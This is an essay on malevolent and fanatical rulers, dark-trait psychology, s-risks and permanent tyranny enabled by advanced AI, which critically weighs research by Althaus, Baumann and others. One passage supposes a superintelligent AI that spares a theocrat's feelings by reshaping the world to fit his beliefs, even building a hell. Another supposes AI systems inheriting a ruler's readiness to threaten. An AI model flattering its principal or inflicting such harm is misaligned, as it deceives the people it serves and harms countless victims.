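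Milder forms of malice are common. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a 16-item questionnaire on the dark factor. About one in six agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant joining them in hell. Just over a fifth said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Some of them were surely joking, and agreeing with a statement is very different from torturing someone. But people usually have more reason to hide such wishes than to exaggerate them.

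### Two meanings of "malevolent"

Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for the extreme end of these scales. The term covers the few people who would, for example, enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to make their own position safer, not the many who flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment.

*What is malevolence?* defines malevolence more widely, as a tendency to disvalue, or to fail to value, others' well-being. Most people give a stranger's well-being a small but positive weight compared with their own. The wider definition covers people who give it no weight, so the stranger's pain doesn't matter to them, and people who give it negative weight, so they count the stranger's pain as a gain. It also includes traits outside the tetrad, such as spite, which is a willingness to accept a loss to oneself in order to hurt somebody else.

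The wider definition suits an article about every kind of person who might misuse powerful AI. But it makes nearly everyone malevolent to some extent, as the article accepts, and it doesn't distinguish callous people from cruel ones. Unlike a ruler with a w of zero, a ruler with a negative w has a reason to keep hurting people after it stops being useful. Below, "malevolent" has the narrower meaning.

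### Indifference, ambition and fanaticism

King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as a private business. His forces cut off workers' hands as punishment, and millions of people died. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes this mainly to greed. Leopold may also have had dark traits, but he could have done what he did without enjoying anyone's pain, as long as he cared very little about it. If machines could have harvested the rubber more cheaply, he would have lost most of his reason to terrorize the workers.

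Ordinary ambition is different again. Imagine a junior minister who has wanted to be prime minister for twenty years. She courts journalists, claims credit for her staff's ideas and drops a friend who has become an embarrassment. Then someone offers her a rival's stolen medical records, and she refuses. She loses the leadership contest and goes back to her seat in parliament. She wants power badly, but there are things she won't do to get it, whereas a person high in Machiavellianism would have used the records.

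Ideological fanaticism combines absolute certainty, hatred of a supposedly evil camp and readiness to use any means. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes it as most dangerous when all three are strong. A Nazi who treated his racial theories as only probable might still change his mind, and someone who hates but would never use force is much less of a threat. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

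Malevolent people are usually self-centred, while many fanatics will sacrifice themselves. For example, a seventeen-year-old Red Guard in 1966, during Mao's Cultural Revolution, might be kind to her friends and willing to die for Mao, yet beat her teacher because she is sure that he is a class enemy. She gains nothing from it, and if she lost her faith in Mao she might be horrified at what she had done. The serial killer Ted Bundy, by contrast, was malevolent but served no cause.

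A person can be both malevolent and sincerely committed to a cause. Stalin probably had highly elevated dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before it could have brought him much. A record of sacrifice for a cause therefore doesn't show that someone is safe to trust with power.

### Do people with these traits reach power more often?

The broadest evidence concerns psychopathy. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 studies. People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders and, according to Medical News Today, slightly less likely to be effective ones, but both correlations were weak. Credé said in a 2018 Iowa State University release that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

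A small advantage can add up over a career. If people high in psychopathy were 10 per cent more likely than others to win each promotion, and reaching the top took seven promotions, they would be almost twice as common at the top as at the bottom (1.1^7 is about 1.95). This is only an illustration. If their poor performance began to hold them back halfway up, they might be rarer at the top than at the bottom.

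The meta-analysis also found a difference between men and women. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms write that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies, while women are penalised for behaving in stereotypically "male" ways.

Studies of managers suggest how such people get ahead. *What is malevolence?* summarises a study by Babiak and colleagues (2010), which found that psychopaths in companies were poor team players, managed people badly and got negative reviews from subordinates. But they communicated well, seemed to think strategically and sometimes impressed their superiors, who usually decide on promotions. Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010) surveyed more than 300 white-collar workers and found substantially more psychopathy at the upper levels of companies. Sanz-García and colleagues put the rate of psychopathy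 at 12.9 per cent in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. This is nearly three times their figure for adults in general, but it depends on the same self-reports and cut-offs.

Narcissists also become leaders more often than other people, and *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, attributes this to their extraversion. They aren't more effective in the job. So people may be choosing them because they are talkative and sociable, rather than because they are vain.

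Craig Neumann, a psychologist who surveys dark and "light" traits around the world, disagrees with much of this. He told PsyPost that people with malevolent traits "do not get ahead", although they cheat and manipulate others for their own gain. His claim is about people in general, and it may be true of most people with these traits. The impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with prison, psychiatric admissions and homelessness. But if dark traits ruin many careers and help a few, people with them could do badly on average and still be over-represented among rulers.

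The most relevant study of politicians is Nai and Toros's *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), which compared 157 candidates from 81 elections held between June 2016 and July 2019. Fourteen were leaders with autocratic tendencies, among them Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Duterte, Bolsonaro, Netanyahu and Trump. More than 1,800 scholars rated the candidates' personalities, with an average of 6.3 raters per candidate. The autocrats scored significantly higher on all three dark triad traits, even when compared only with other right-wing politicians. They were also rated less agreeable and less emotionally stable. Individuals varied, and the University of Amsterdam (2020) notes that Putin scored relatively high on strategic planning.

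The raters had never assessed these people in person. They knew the candidates' policies and reputations, and a scholar who thinks a president is destroying democracy may well rate him as callous for that reason. About 80 per cent of the experts Nai and Toros contacted didn't reply, and those who did leaned slightly to the left. Nai and Toros chose the fourteen autocrats themselves, from leaders whom observers commonly describe that way. They also compared politicians with other politicians, so their result shows at most which politicians go on to weaken the limits on their power, not that dark traits help anyone enter politics. The study didn't measure sadism, the trait that matters most for s-risks.

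Maier and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of reputation by asking candidates for German state parliaments to rate themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on the dark factor than German students did. The gap is sizeable, and one might expect politicians to understate such traits. But the questionnaire had only six items, and students don't represent the public well.

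None of these studies includes a totalitarian ruler. Althaus and Baumann list many dictators who showed malevolent traits, including Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and two of the Kims. Such a list doesn't show how often malevolent people tried to seize power and failed, or how many autocrats weren't malevolent. The better argument that dictators tend to be malevolent is that the competition for power favours malevolent people. In a revolution or a purge, somebody who won't betray or kill a colleague is at a serious disadvantage against somebody who will. If this effect is strong enough, it hardly matters whether 1 or 5 per cent of the population are psychopaths, because a few candidates are enough.

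### Do individual leaders change what happens?

It's hard to tell how much a leader matters, because countries often change leaders when something else is changing too. When a government falls after a lost war, its successor's policies reflect the defeat as well as the new leader. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken addressed this problem by studying leaders who died in office, because the timing of such deaths usually has little to do with the economy. They found that economic growth tended to shift after these deaths, most strongly in autocracies, where fewer people can stop a leader from doing what he wants.

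This is good evidence that it matters who rules, but weaker evidence of why. One leader might be better for growth than another because he understands inflation, and growth is a poor measure of cruelty. Gallagher and Allen (2014) looked more directly at personality and found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But there have been fewer than fifty presidents, and many other things affect whether a president goes to war.

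There are also some rough historical comparisons, such as Khrushchev's milder rule after Stalin. Althaus and Baumann also mention Juan Carlos I, who succeeded Franco as Spain's head of state and helped to dismantle the dictatorship. In both countries, a new person took over much the same system of government and used it differently. But Khrushchev's gentler rule wasn't due to his personality alone, because the senior members of his party had just lived through decades of terror and didn't want more.

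### Diagnosing dead dictators

These comparisons assume that we know what the leaders were like. Althaus and Baumann concede in a footnote that historians and journalists may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm but overlook the same signs in leaders who did more good. If Stalin had died in 1921, he might be remembered as one of many harsh men in a brutal civil war, but biographers read his early life differently because they know about the Great Terror.

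Some of the evidence is also second-hand. The claim that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the July 1944 plotters being hanged comes from Albert Speer, his armaments minister, who spent his later years distancing himself from the regime. The claim that Mao took pleasure in watching torture comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography, which many China scholars have criticised as one-sided. Stalin's detailed instructions for torturing prisoners are stronger evidence because they show what he did at the time and don't depend on someone's later impression of him.

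People who dealt with these men often misjudged them. Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill said Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman, after meeting Stalin, thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomatic. Still, the traits look much more obvious in retrospect than they did to experienced politicians who met these men, and a future tyrant may be just as hard to recognise.

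### Does power itself make people worse?

Keeping malevolent people out of office helps if such people seek power, but it won't be enough if office itself makes people malevolent. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite two studies. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) found that corruption among leaders depended on how much power they had and on their testosterone. Cislak and colleagues (2018) distinguished power over other people from control over one's own life, and concluded that only power over others corrupts.

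Researchers can't run experiments that give people absolute power for decades, so it's unclear how far such findings apply to dictators. *What is malevolence?* lists the effect of power on malevolent behaviour as an open question.

When a ruler acts cruelly, it can be hard to tell from outside whether he became crueller in office or was cruel all along and can now act on it. Personality traits are fairly stable over adult life, and genetic differences account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation between people, which favours the second explanation, at least in part. Several dictators also held their convictions before they gained power. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906.

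But we can infer little from stability over an ordinary lifetime about a ruler who lives for many centuries. Even a slight tendency for power to corrupt could have a large effect over that time, especially if nobody dares to contradict him. A benevolent dictator with no term limit is therefore a risk too, though a much smaller one than a sadist.

### Could institutions and ideologies explain it better?

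Many historians would say this puts too much weight on personality. To murder six million Jews, Hitler needed a collapsing republic, a modern bureaucracy, an ideology with deep roots and a great many people willing to take part. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s showed that ordinary volunteers would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If ordinary people can do terrible things in the wrong situation, perhaps we should focus on changing the situation.

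Institutions might even shape personality. *Citizens in democratic countries have more benevolent traits, fewer malevolent traits* describes a large survey in which people in more democratic countries reported fewer dark traits and more kindness and empathy. This correlation could also arise because kinder people are better at sustaining a democracy, and Neumann himself thinks that institutions and personality influence each other.

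Althaus and Baumann concede a lot to this objection, writing that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities and could pose even greater risks in the long run. Their first reply is that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. That may be a good reason to work on malevolence, but it doesn't show that personality causes atrocities.

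They also argue that the two causes, malevolence and ideology, are hard to separate. Surveys link dark traits to political extremism, support for political violence and sympathy for racist movements, so malevolent people seem drawn to dangerous ideologies. Once in charge, they can make the ideology worse, as Stalin and Mao did with Marxism. This seems right to me about leaders, but the surveys mostly measure attitudes, and the influence could partly run the other way, since someone who spends years in a movement that praises ruthlessness may become more ruthless.

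Their last argument is an analogy with murder. Poverty and social norms affect the murder rate, but psychopathy also strongly predicts who commits murder. They see no reason why personality would help cause small atrocities but not large ones. The analogy works better for the person giving the orders than for the thousands who carry them out, because a murderer usually acts alone, while a genocide needs clerks and train drivers, most of whom have fairly normal personalities.

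Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent leaders make extremism, great-power war, reckless decisions and global totalitarianism more likely, but they call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in them. Advanced AI could make a ruler's personality matter more, though, since a ruler who no longer needed clerks and soldiers would be freer to act on his own wishes.

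### Who did the killing since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* tries to measure how much killing different regimes and motives have caused. Althaus and his co-authors found 116 cases of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and together about 266 million. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of these deaths. The article considers fanaticism a major driver of all ten except the First World War and Leopold's Congo.

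They then took the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which cover 253 million of the 266 million, and sorted the deaths by the type of regime responsible and by motive. Totalitarian regimes account for 60 per cent, authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Fanatical actors of all kinds account for 69 per cent. Clearly non-fanatical actors account for 16 per cent, which leaves another 15 per cent in neither group. The published totals also show how far totalitarianism and fanaticism overlap:

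| Deaths since 1800, in millions | Fanatical actors | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| Everyone else | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

More than half of the deaths are in the top left cell. The 60 per cent figure is even more striking because totalitarian regimes have existed for only about half of the period and have never ruled most of the world.

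With three exceptions, the counts cover only deliberate killing. Althaus and his co-authors focus on intentional harm because they expect technology to reduce accidental harm and make the future depend more on what powerful people want. They include the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They leave out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, and the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million. The three exceptions are nineteenth-century cases, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, for which they also count deaths from hunger and disease because the records are poor.

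Adding both sets of famines back hardly changes the totalitarian share, which stays at about 59 per cent. But the democratic share rises from under 3 per cent to roughly a tenth if Britain counts as a democracy, which is generous for much of the nineteenth century. So the finding about totalitarian regimes is fairly robust, but the one about democracies depends on leaving out deaths from neglect.

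The figures for motive are less certain than those for regimes. It's easier to agree that Stalin's Soviet Union was totalitarian than to say how many of its victims died because of fanaticism. Althaus and his co-authors, who point out that they aren't historians, made these classifications themselves, and they assign deaths to fanatical actors even where other causes, such as economic collapse or rivalry between states, also played a part. Death counts also miss much of the suffering. North Korea's death toll in recent decades is only a few hundred thousand, but the regime has kept most of its 26 million inhabitants in poverty and fear.

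The article treats fanaticism as a separate cause partly because it tends to come before totalitarian regimes. Someone who believes much of humanity is evil can't accept those people's right to vote or speak, so fanatics who win power have a reason to build a totalitarian state. Fanaticism could also outlast such states. A small group of fanatics with powerful intent-aligned AI might do enormous harm without governing a country.

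Fanaticism may be a larger danger than malevolence. Many people with dark traits dislike having them, and most want things for themselves, such as wealth and admiration, that others could offer them in a bargain. Fanatics are more likely to approve of their own hatred after thinking it over, and some want their enemies to suffer forever. They may also regard any compromise as betrayal. But the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had highly elevated dark traits too. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all both fanatical and malevolent, so we can't tell from the death counts how many people would have died if they had been only one or the other.

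## The suffering-focused argument: deliberate cruelty without limit

Even the cruellest dictators of the twentieth century had limits. They needed guards and prisons, their victims died, and eventually they died too. Suffering-focused longtermists worry about a ruler without those limits. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some people value the suffering of others, either for its own sake or as deserved punishment.
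2. Such people may gain lasting power.
3. Advanced technology lets whoever controls it decide what exists, including how many minds there are and what they feel.
4. Once a ruler has no rivals left, nobody can restrain him.

If all four are true, one ruler could cause more suffering than there has been in all of history.

The second premise rests on the record of malevolent and fanatical dictators, and on the prospect that AI could keep a ruler in power permanently. The other premises need more support. The premises are qualified with "some" and "may", so they show that the outcome is possible, not that it is likely. People who prioritize reducing suffering think a small probability is reason enough to worry. If there is a one in a thousand chance of a future with a million times as much suffering as all of history, the expected amount is still a thousand times history's total.

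### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering. In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose. In an incidental s-risk, people pursue some other aim in a way that happens to cause a great deal of suffering. They may not care about it, or they may dislike it but not enough to choose an alternative. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals starving and eating each other on millions of planets would be a natural s-risk, but an incidental one if humans had taken them there.

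Baumann's examples of incidental s-risks mostly involve artificial minds. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so artificial learners might also learn faster with something like it. An AI might simulate huge numbers of people to find out how humans behave. People have long enjoyed violent entertainment, and the characters in a future game might be able to feel what happens to them.

The agential examples are more familiar and include sadism, hatred of another tribe or religion, vengeful punishment, and threats in an escalating war. Baumann names malevolent traits in powerful people as a key factor that worsens these risks. He is less concerned about natural s-risks, because nobody has seen any sign of alien life and there is little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering.

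None of this has happened yet on the scale he has in mind. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes factory farming as structurally similar to an incidental s-risk, only smaller.

### Why deliberate harm might come to dominate

Most suffering in the past came from causes such as starvation, smallpox and death in childbirth, which had little to do with cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this will change. Deaths from hunger and infection have fallen dramatically since 1800 because people wanted to prevent them and learned how. A civilisation with far better technology could prevent almost anything it wanted to, so the suffering that remained would mostly exist because someone powerful wanted it or didn't mind it.

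A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Let c be the cost of preventing one unit of somebody else's suffering, and let w be the weight an agent gives to that unit. He prevents the suffering if

w > c.

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.05, he lets it happen. If better technology lowers c to 0.001, he prevents it, without having become any kinder. Many people hope factory farming will end this way, once animal-free meat is cheap and tastes the same.

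Now suppose w is −0.01. This agent will pay up to 0.01 to cause a unit of suffering, and technology makes that cheaper too. Progress therefore leads a cruel person to create more suffering, even though it leads a mildly kind person to end it. Someone with a w of exactly zero won't spend anything either way, but other people could pay him to choose the painless method. They would have to pay the cruel agent more, because he would be giving up something he wanted.

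The third premise also affects the number of victims. A dictator today can torture only people who exist. If computers can run conscious minds, a future dictator could create as many as his hardware allowed, copy them and keep them from dying. Nobody knows whether software can be conscious, and if it can't, the possible number of victims is much smaller.

Time alone could still make the suffering very large. Suppose a regime kept 80 million people, 1 per cent of today's population, in constant torment and replaced those who died. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for thirty years on average, their lives add up to three trillion years. The regime would inflict that many years of torment in about 37,500 years. Whether this would be an s-risk depends on how much weight one gives to the suffering of all the animals that have ever lived.

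### Sadism in the laboratory

The first premise is partly an empirical claim about what people enjoy. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus tested whether ordinary students who admitted to enjoying cruelty would act on it.

Researchers told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. Nineteen students chose to kill and another nineteen chose to help.

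The students also answered a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Those who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill the bugs, after allowing for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. The scores had no relation to how easily a student felt disgust, so a lack of disgust doesn't explain the result. Among the high scorers, those who killed bugs reported much more pleasure afterwards than those who did something else. But with so few students, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, per point on the sadism scale, ran from 1.09, which is almost no effect, to 10.76.

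In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent, supposedly in the next room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with up to five seconds of loud white noise. The opponent always set the noise to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. When blasting took no extra work, students high in sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts. Other students had to count letters in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast, and then only those high in sadism were willing to do the work.

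This last result is the most relevant to the argument because it separates cruelty from callousness. A callous person will hurt somebody when doing so is useful or requires no sacrifice. The sadists accepted boredom for the chance to hurt someone, which is what a negative w means. However, that group had only 39 students, and the harm was a noise.

A later study used the same two tasks. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, 11 per cent of participants felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 per cent after blasting noise. These participants were mostly students too, and most were women, who tend to score lower on sadism. The experiments show that some ordinary people enjoy mild cruelty, but not how many would enjoy severe cruelty, because no ethics committee would allow that experiment.

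### How many people want a hell?

Many people who would never hurt an innocent person think the guilty ought to suffer. Retributivism holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment, so their suffering is good in itself, even if it deters nobody. Most people's intuitions are at least partly retributive, but they usually want to punish only a small number of serious wrongdoers, and they want the punishment to end. Althaus and his co-authors worry about fanatics who drop both limits. To find out how common such attitudes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria.

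Their main measure combines three answers. A respondent had to:

- agree (at least 5 on a seven-point scale) that if there were no hell, we should create one to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever;
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with options that started at "Not at all";
- put the share of all people who deserve unbearable pain forever at 1 per cent or more.

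Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was between 19 and 25 per cent. Althaus and his co-authors also tried two other statements in place of the one about hell:

| Statement the respondent agreed with, besides giving the other two answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
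|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of respondents thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the share at 7 per cent or more, which is over half a billion people today.

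These numbers are startling, but they should be treated with caution. The respondents were people who take online surveys, often for money, and they weren't representative of their countries. For example, 39 per cent of the Americans recruited through the platform Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of those recruited through another platform, Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the national one. Prolific supplied the American and British samples for the comparison of single answers, and Positly supplied the other four, so differences between countries may partly reflect differences between platforms. Translation could also have affected the answers. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of nations by cruelty.

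Many people also answered carelessly. Althaus and his co-authors dropped nearly two-thirds of the respondents for failing an attention check, admitting to answering dishonestly, or giving inconsistent answers, such as saying that 80 per cent of humanity deserves extremely happy lives and 60 per cent deserves unbearable pain forever. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent met the criteria. Even among those who remained, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent gave all three answers.

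Careless answers can't easily explain the whole result. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement three times in seven. If he then had ten durations to choose from, he would give all three answers only about 4 per cent of the time. The results were similar, though a little less harsh, in a stricter sample of 748 people who showed signs of serious engagement.

It's harder to rule out that respondents endorsed more than they would actually want done. Althaus and his co-authors point out that someone reading quickly may take the question as a chance to express strong disapproval of evil people. Others may think of hell as a deterrent that would rarely have to be used. People can also have vengeful feelings without wanting to act on them. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want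 to carry it out.

Agreeing with a statement is usually far from doing something terrible, because the deed takes effort and other people's help. Althaus and his co-authors reply that AI might remove most of that distance, since a person would only have to tell it what he wants. They compare this to the crew of the plane that bombed Hiroshima, who probably couldn't have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. A ruler deciding whether to inflict eternal torture would presumably think longer than a respondent rushing to finish a survey, but he would also have nobody's disapproval to fear.

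We can infer even less about rulers from the survey, because they aren't a random sample of the population. Support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism and of 0.26 to 0.37 with several items meant to measure fanaticism, such as the belief that some sources of knowledge should never be doubted. So the people we would least want in power are only modestly more likely to want a hell. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

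The argument requires only that some people hold these values. Even if nine out of ten respondents who gave all three answers didn't mean them, one or two people in a hundred would still hold these values, so the first premise seems likely to be true. The chance that one of these people ends up with unlimited power is much harder to estimate, and the survey offers little evidence about it.

### Threats and failed bargains

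The fourth premise is stronger than the argument needs. Fanatics who controlled only 1 per cent of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering if their neighbours left them alone. The neighbours might do so for the same reasons they might tolerate a tyranny within one country. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that attacking another power may become much harder than defending against one, and that the neighbours may doubt that digital minds can suffer.

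Conflict between rivals creates a second route to deliberate suffering. One side may threaten to do something terrible unless the other gives in. Nobody suffers directly if the threat works, but if it fails, the side that made it may carry it out so that others will believe its next threat. This can happen even if neither side is sadistic. If one side cares a great deal about suffering, the most effective threat against it may be to create a lot of suffering.

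Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people make such outcomes more likely because they are more willing to make threats. They cite Jonason and colleagues (2012), who found that people high in the dark triad traits use more "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. They also cite Ullrich and colleagues (2001), who found that antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group. Only 45 per cent of those offenders had been convicted of robbery or extortion, so the second finding is weak evidence of a willingness to threaten. We can't infer much from either finding about how a head of state would behave in a nuclear crisis.

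A better reason for concern is that bargaining with a cruel ruler may fail because nobody can trust him to refrain from cruelty. Suppose he threatens to torture a million prisoners unless a neighbouring state hands over a province. An ordinary ruler would gain little by carrying out such a threat after the neighbour had refused, so the neighbour might not believe him. The cruel ruler would enjoy carrying it out, so the neighbour believes his threat but, for the same reason, doesn't believe his promise to spare the prisoners if he gets the province. Since he would probably break that promise, the neighbour has no reason to hand over the province, and the bargain fails.

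Althaus and his co-authors describe this problem mainly for fanatics, whose victims know that the fanatics consider them evil and deserving of punishment. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. Two years later Hitler broke his pact with Stalin. Fanatics may also refuse to bargain over anything they hold sacred, because they don't think any concession could make up for it. Althaus and Baumann add that AI systems might inherit a malevolent person's readiness to threaten, which would be especially dangerous if those systems did the negotiating.

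The two routes to deliberate suffering, torture for pleasure and threats, depend on different conditions. A single worldwide tyranny would end most threats between states because the ruler would have no rival states to threaten. It would also make a ruler who tortures for pleasure most dangerous, because nobody could stop him from harming his own subjects.

### How many victims would be enough?

A sadist may not want very many victims, because he has limited time and can't watch a billion people at once. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist David Chester describes sadistic pleasure as brief and followed by anger and sadness. The sadist may respond by looking for another victim, much as a heavy drinker treats a hangover with another drink. On this account he would never be satisfied, but he would hurt people one after another. If he tortured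 a thousand people a year for a million years, he would have a billion victims, which is appalling but a tiny fraction of what the same technology could do.

The number of people punished can grow with the population. Someone who thinks 1 per cent of people deserve eternal pain may think so however many people there are. In a civilisation of 10^16 people, that would mean 10^14 victims, and he wouldn't need to watch any of them. Althaus and his co-authors note that moral aims generally use more resources than selfish ones. Most selfish people would be satisfied with a galaxy or two, while a fanatic may want every galaxy to follow his doctrine.

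Neither a belief in punishment nor sadism leads to unlimited suffering on its own. A believer in punishment wants only the guilty to suffer, so he has no reason to create new people to punish, and he might eventually run out of enemies. A sadist doesn't care about guilt and could create new victims, but he may be content with relatively few. The most dangerous ruler would have both motives, as Stalin and Mao seem to have had.

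A movement might also keep finding new people to punish. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a purity spiral, in which members prove their loyalty by demanding harsher and harsher measures, as they did during the Terror in revolutionary France and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposed executing a heretic rather than torturing him forever could be condemned as a heretic too. Althaus and his co-authors call this dynamic far-fetched. It also requires followers who compete for status, and a ruler who relied on machines might not have any.

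### Would they change their minds?

Fanatics hate their enemies largely because they believe false things about them. A highly capable AI could explain their mistakes to them, and perhaps the hatred would fade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed building AI that does what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. He suggested that even a terrorist group might produce a decent outcome with such an AI, because anyone wise enough to build it would be humble enough to doubt their own commandments. Althaus and his co-authors reply that the terrorists could steal the AI without having the wisdom to build it.

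They also doubt that fanatics want to know more. A religious fanatic may wish he were more devout, not more open-minded. In their example, the leader of a theocracy gets a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. To tell him the truth, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it was trying to serve his wishes and spare his feelings, it might instead change the world to fit his beliefs, even building a hell if he believed in one.

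Most believers would call a man-made hell blasphemy, because they think judgement belongs to God alone. Althaus and his co-authors don't know of any serious theologian who has recommended building one. They worry about the rare ruler who misunderstands his own religion or uses it to excuse what he already wants to do. Secular rulers have also set up torture systems without hell as a model, including in officially atheist states.

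Better information may do less to change a sadist, because his pleasure doesn't depend on a factual mistake. Some people with dark traits wish they didn't have them, and future medicine might help them change, but others are content as they are.

The chance that a tyrant will repent matters more over very long periods. Suppose an immortal tyrant has a 1 per cent chance of repenting in any given century. The chance that he is still cruel after ten thousand years is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. After a hundred thousand years it is about 0.004 per cent. So even a very stubborn ruler would probably free his victims in the end, if he stayed able to change his mind and the odds didn't fall as he got older. But fanatics often regard doubt as a temptation, and one who foresaw that he might soften could order his AI to ignore anything he said later.

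### Incidental suffering may still be larger

Factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, at least 700 times the number of people who died in all the large-scale mass violence since 1800 that Althaus and his co-authors counted. Deaths are a poor measure of suffering, and people disagree about how to compare a chicken with a human being. But farmed animals suffer as a side effect of food production, and if the future resembles the present, most suffering will be a side effect of people pursuing other goals.

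The simple model above depends on preventing suffering becoming cheap, which may not happen. Factory farming was the result of better technology. If something like pain turned out to be the cheapest way to train AI systems or keep them obedient, a company would have to give up money to avoid using it, and its competitors might not be willing to. Althaus thinks deliberate harm is the greater worry, partly because a selfish person will accept a painless method if somebody pays him the difference. But somebody with enough resources has to care enough to pay, and Althaus has said he probably worries more about incidental suffering than the average person who works on s-risks does.

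Suffering inflicted deliberately could be much more intense than suffering caused by indifference. A farmer has no reason to make an animal's pain worse than his business requires, whereas a torturer tries to make pain as bad as he can. If torture were a hundred times worse than the mild pain an indifferent ruler caused, a cruel ruler who used 1 per cent of the world's resources for torture would cause as much suffering as an indifferent one who used all of them. Nobody knows the real ratio. Intensity matters even more to people who think that nothing can make up for the worst agony, and they may fear a few torture chambers more than a vast number of unpleasant factories.

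Baumann helped make the case for taking malevolent leaders seriously, but he doesn't claim that they are the largest source of expected suffering. He lists the relative importance of the different types of s-risk as a question for further research. He also warns that vivid examples tend to seem more representative than they are. This warning applies to the example of an immortal torturer. He adds that all the scenarios he can describe might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest being ones nobody has thought of.

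Tyranny could also increase incidental suffering. A ruler who cares nothing about other people's pain won't make even a small sacrifice to prevent it, and his subjects can't vote for someone who will. But a committee of kind people might do just as much damage if it never occurred to them that their software could feel anything, and keeping malevolent people out of power wouldn't prevent that.

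## The classical argument: the loss of a flourishing future

A classical longtermist would have reason to dread permanent tyranny even if the tyrant never hurt anybody. Humanity could lose nearly everything it might have achieved under better rulers, and the people living under the regime might never notice. The argument goes like this:

1. The future could contain an enormous amount of well-being.
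2. Achieving most of it requires good values and the ability to correct mistakes.
3. A permanent tyranny would fix poor values in place and prevent anyone from correcting them.
4. Therefore a permanent tyranny would lose most of the well-being that the future could have contained.

Ord defines an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value", whether or not its inhabitants are miserable. The definition covers dystopias that a few people force on the rest, those that most inhabitants want, and those that nobody wants but nobody can escape.

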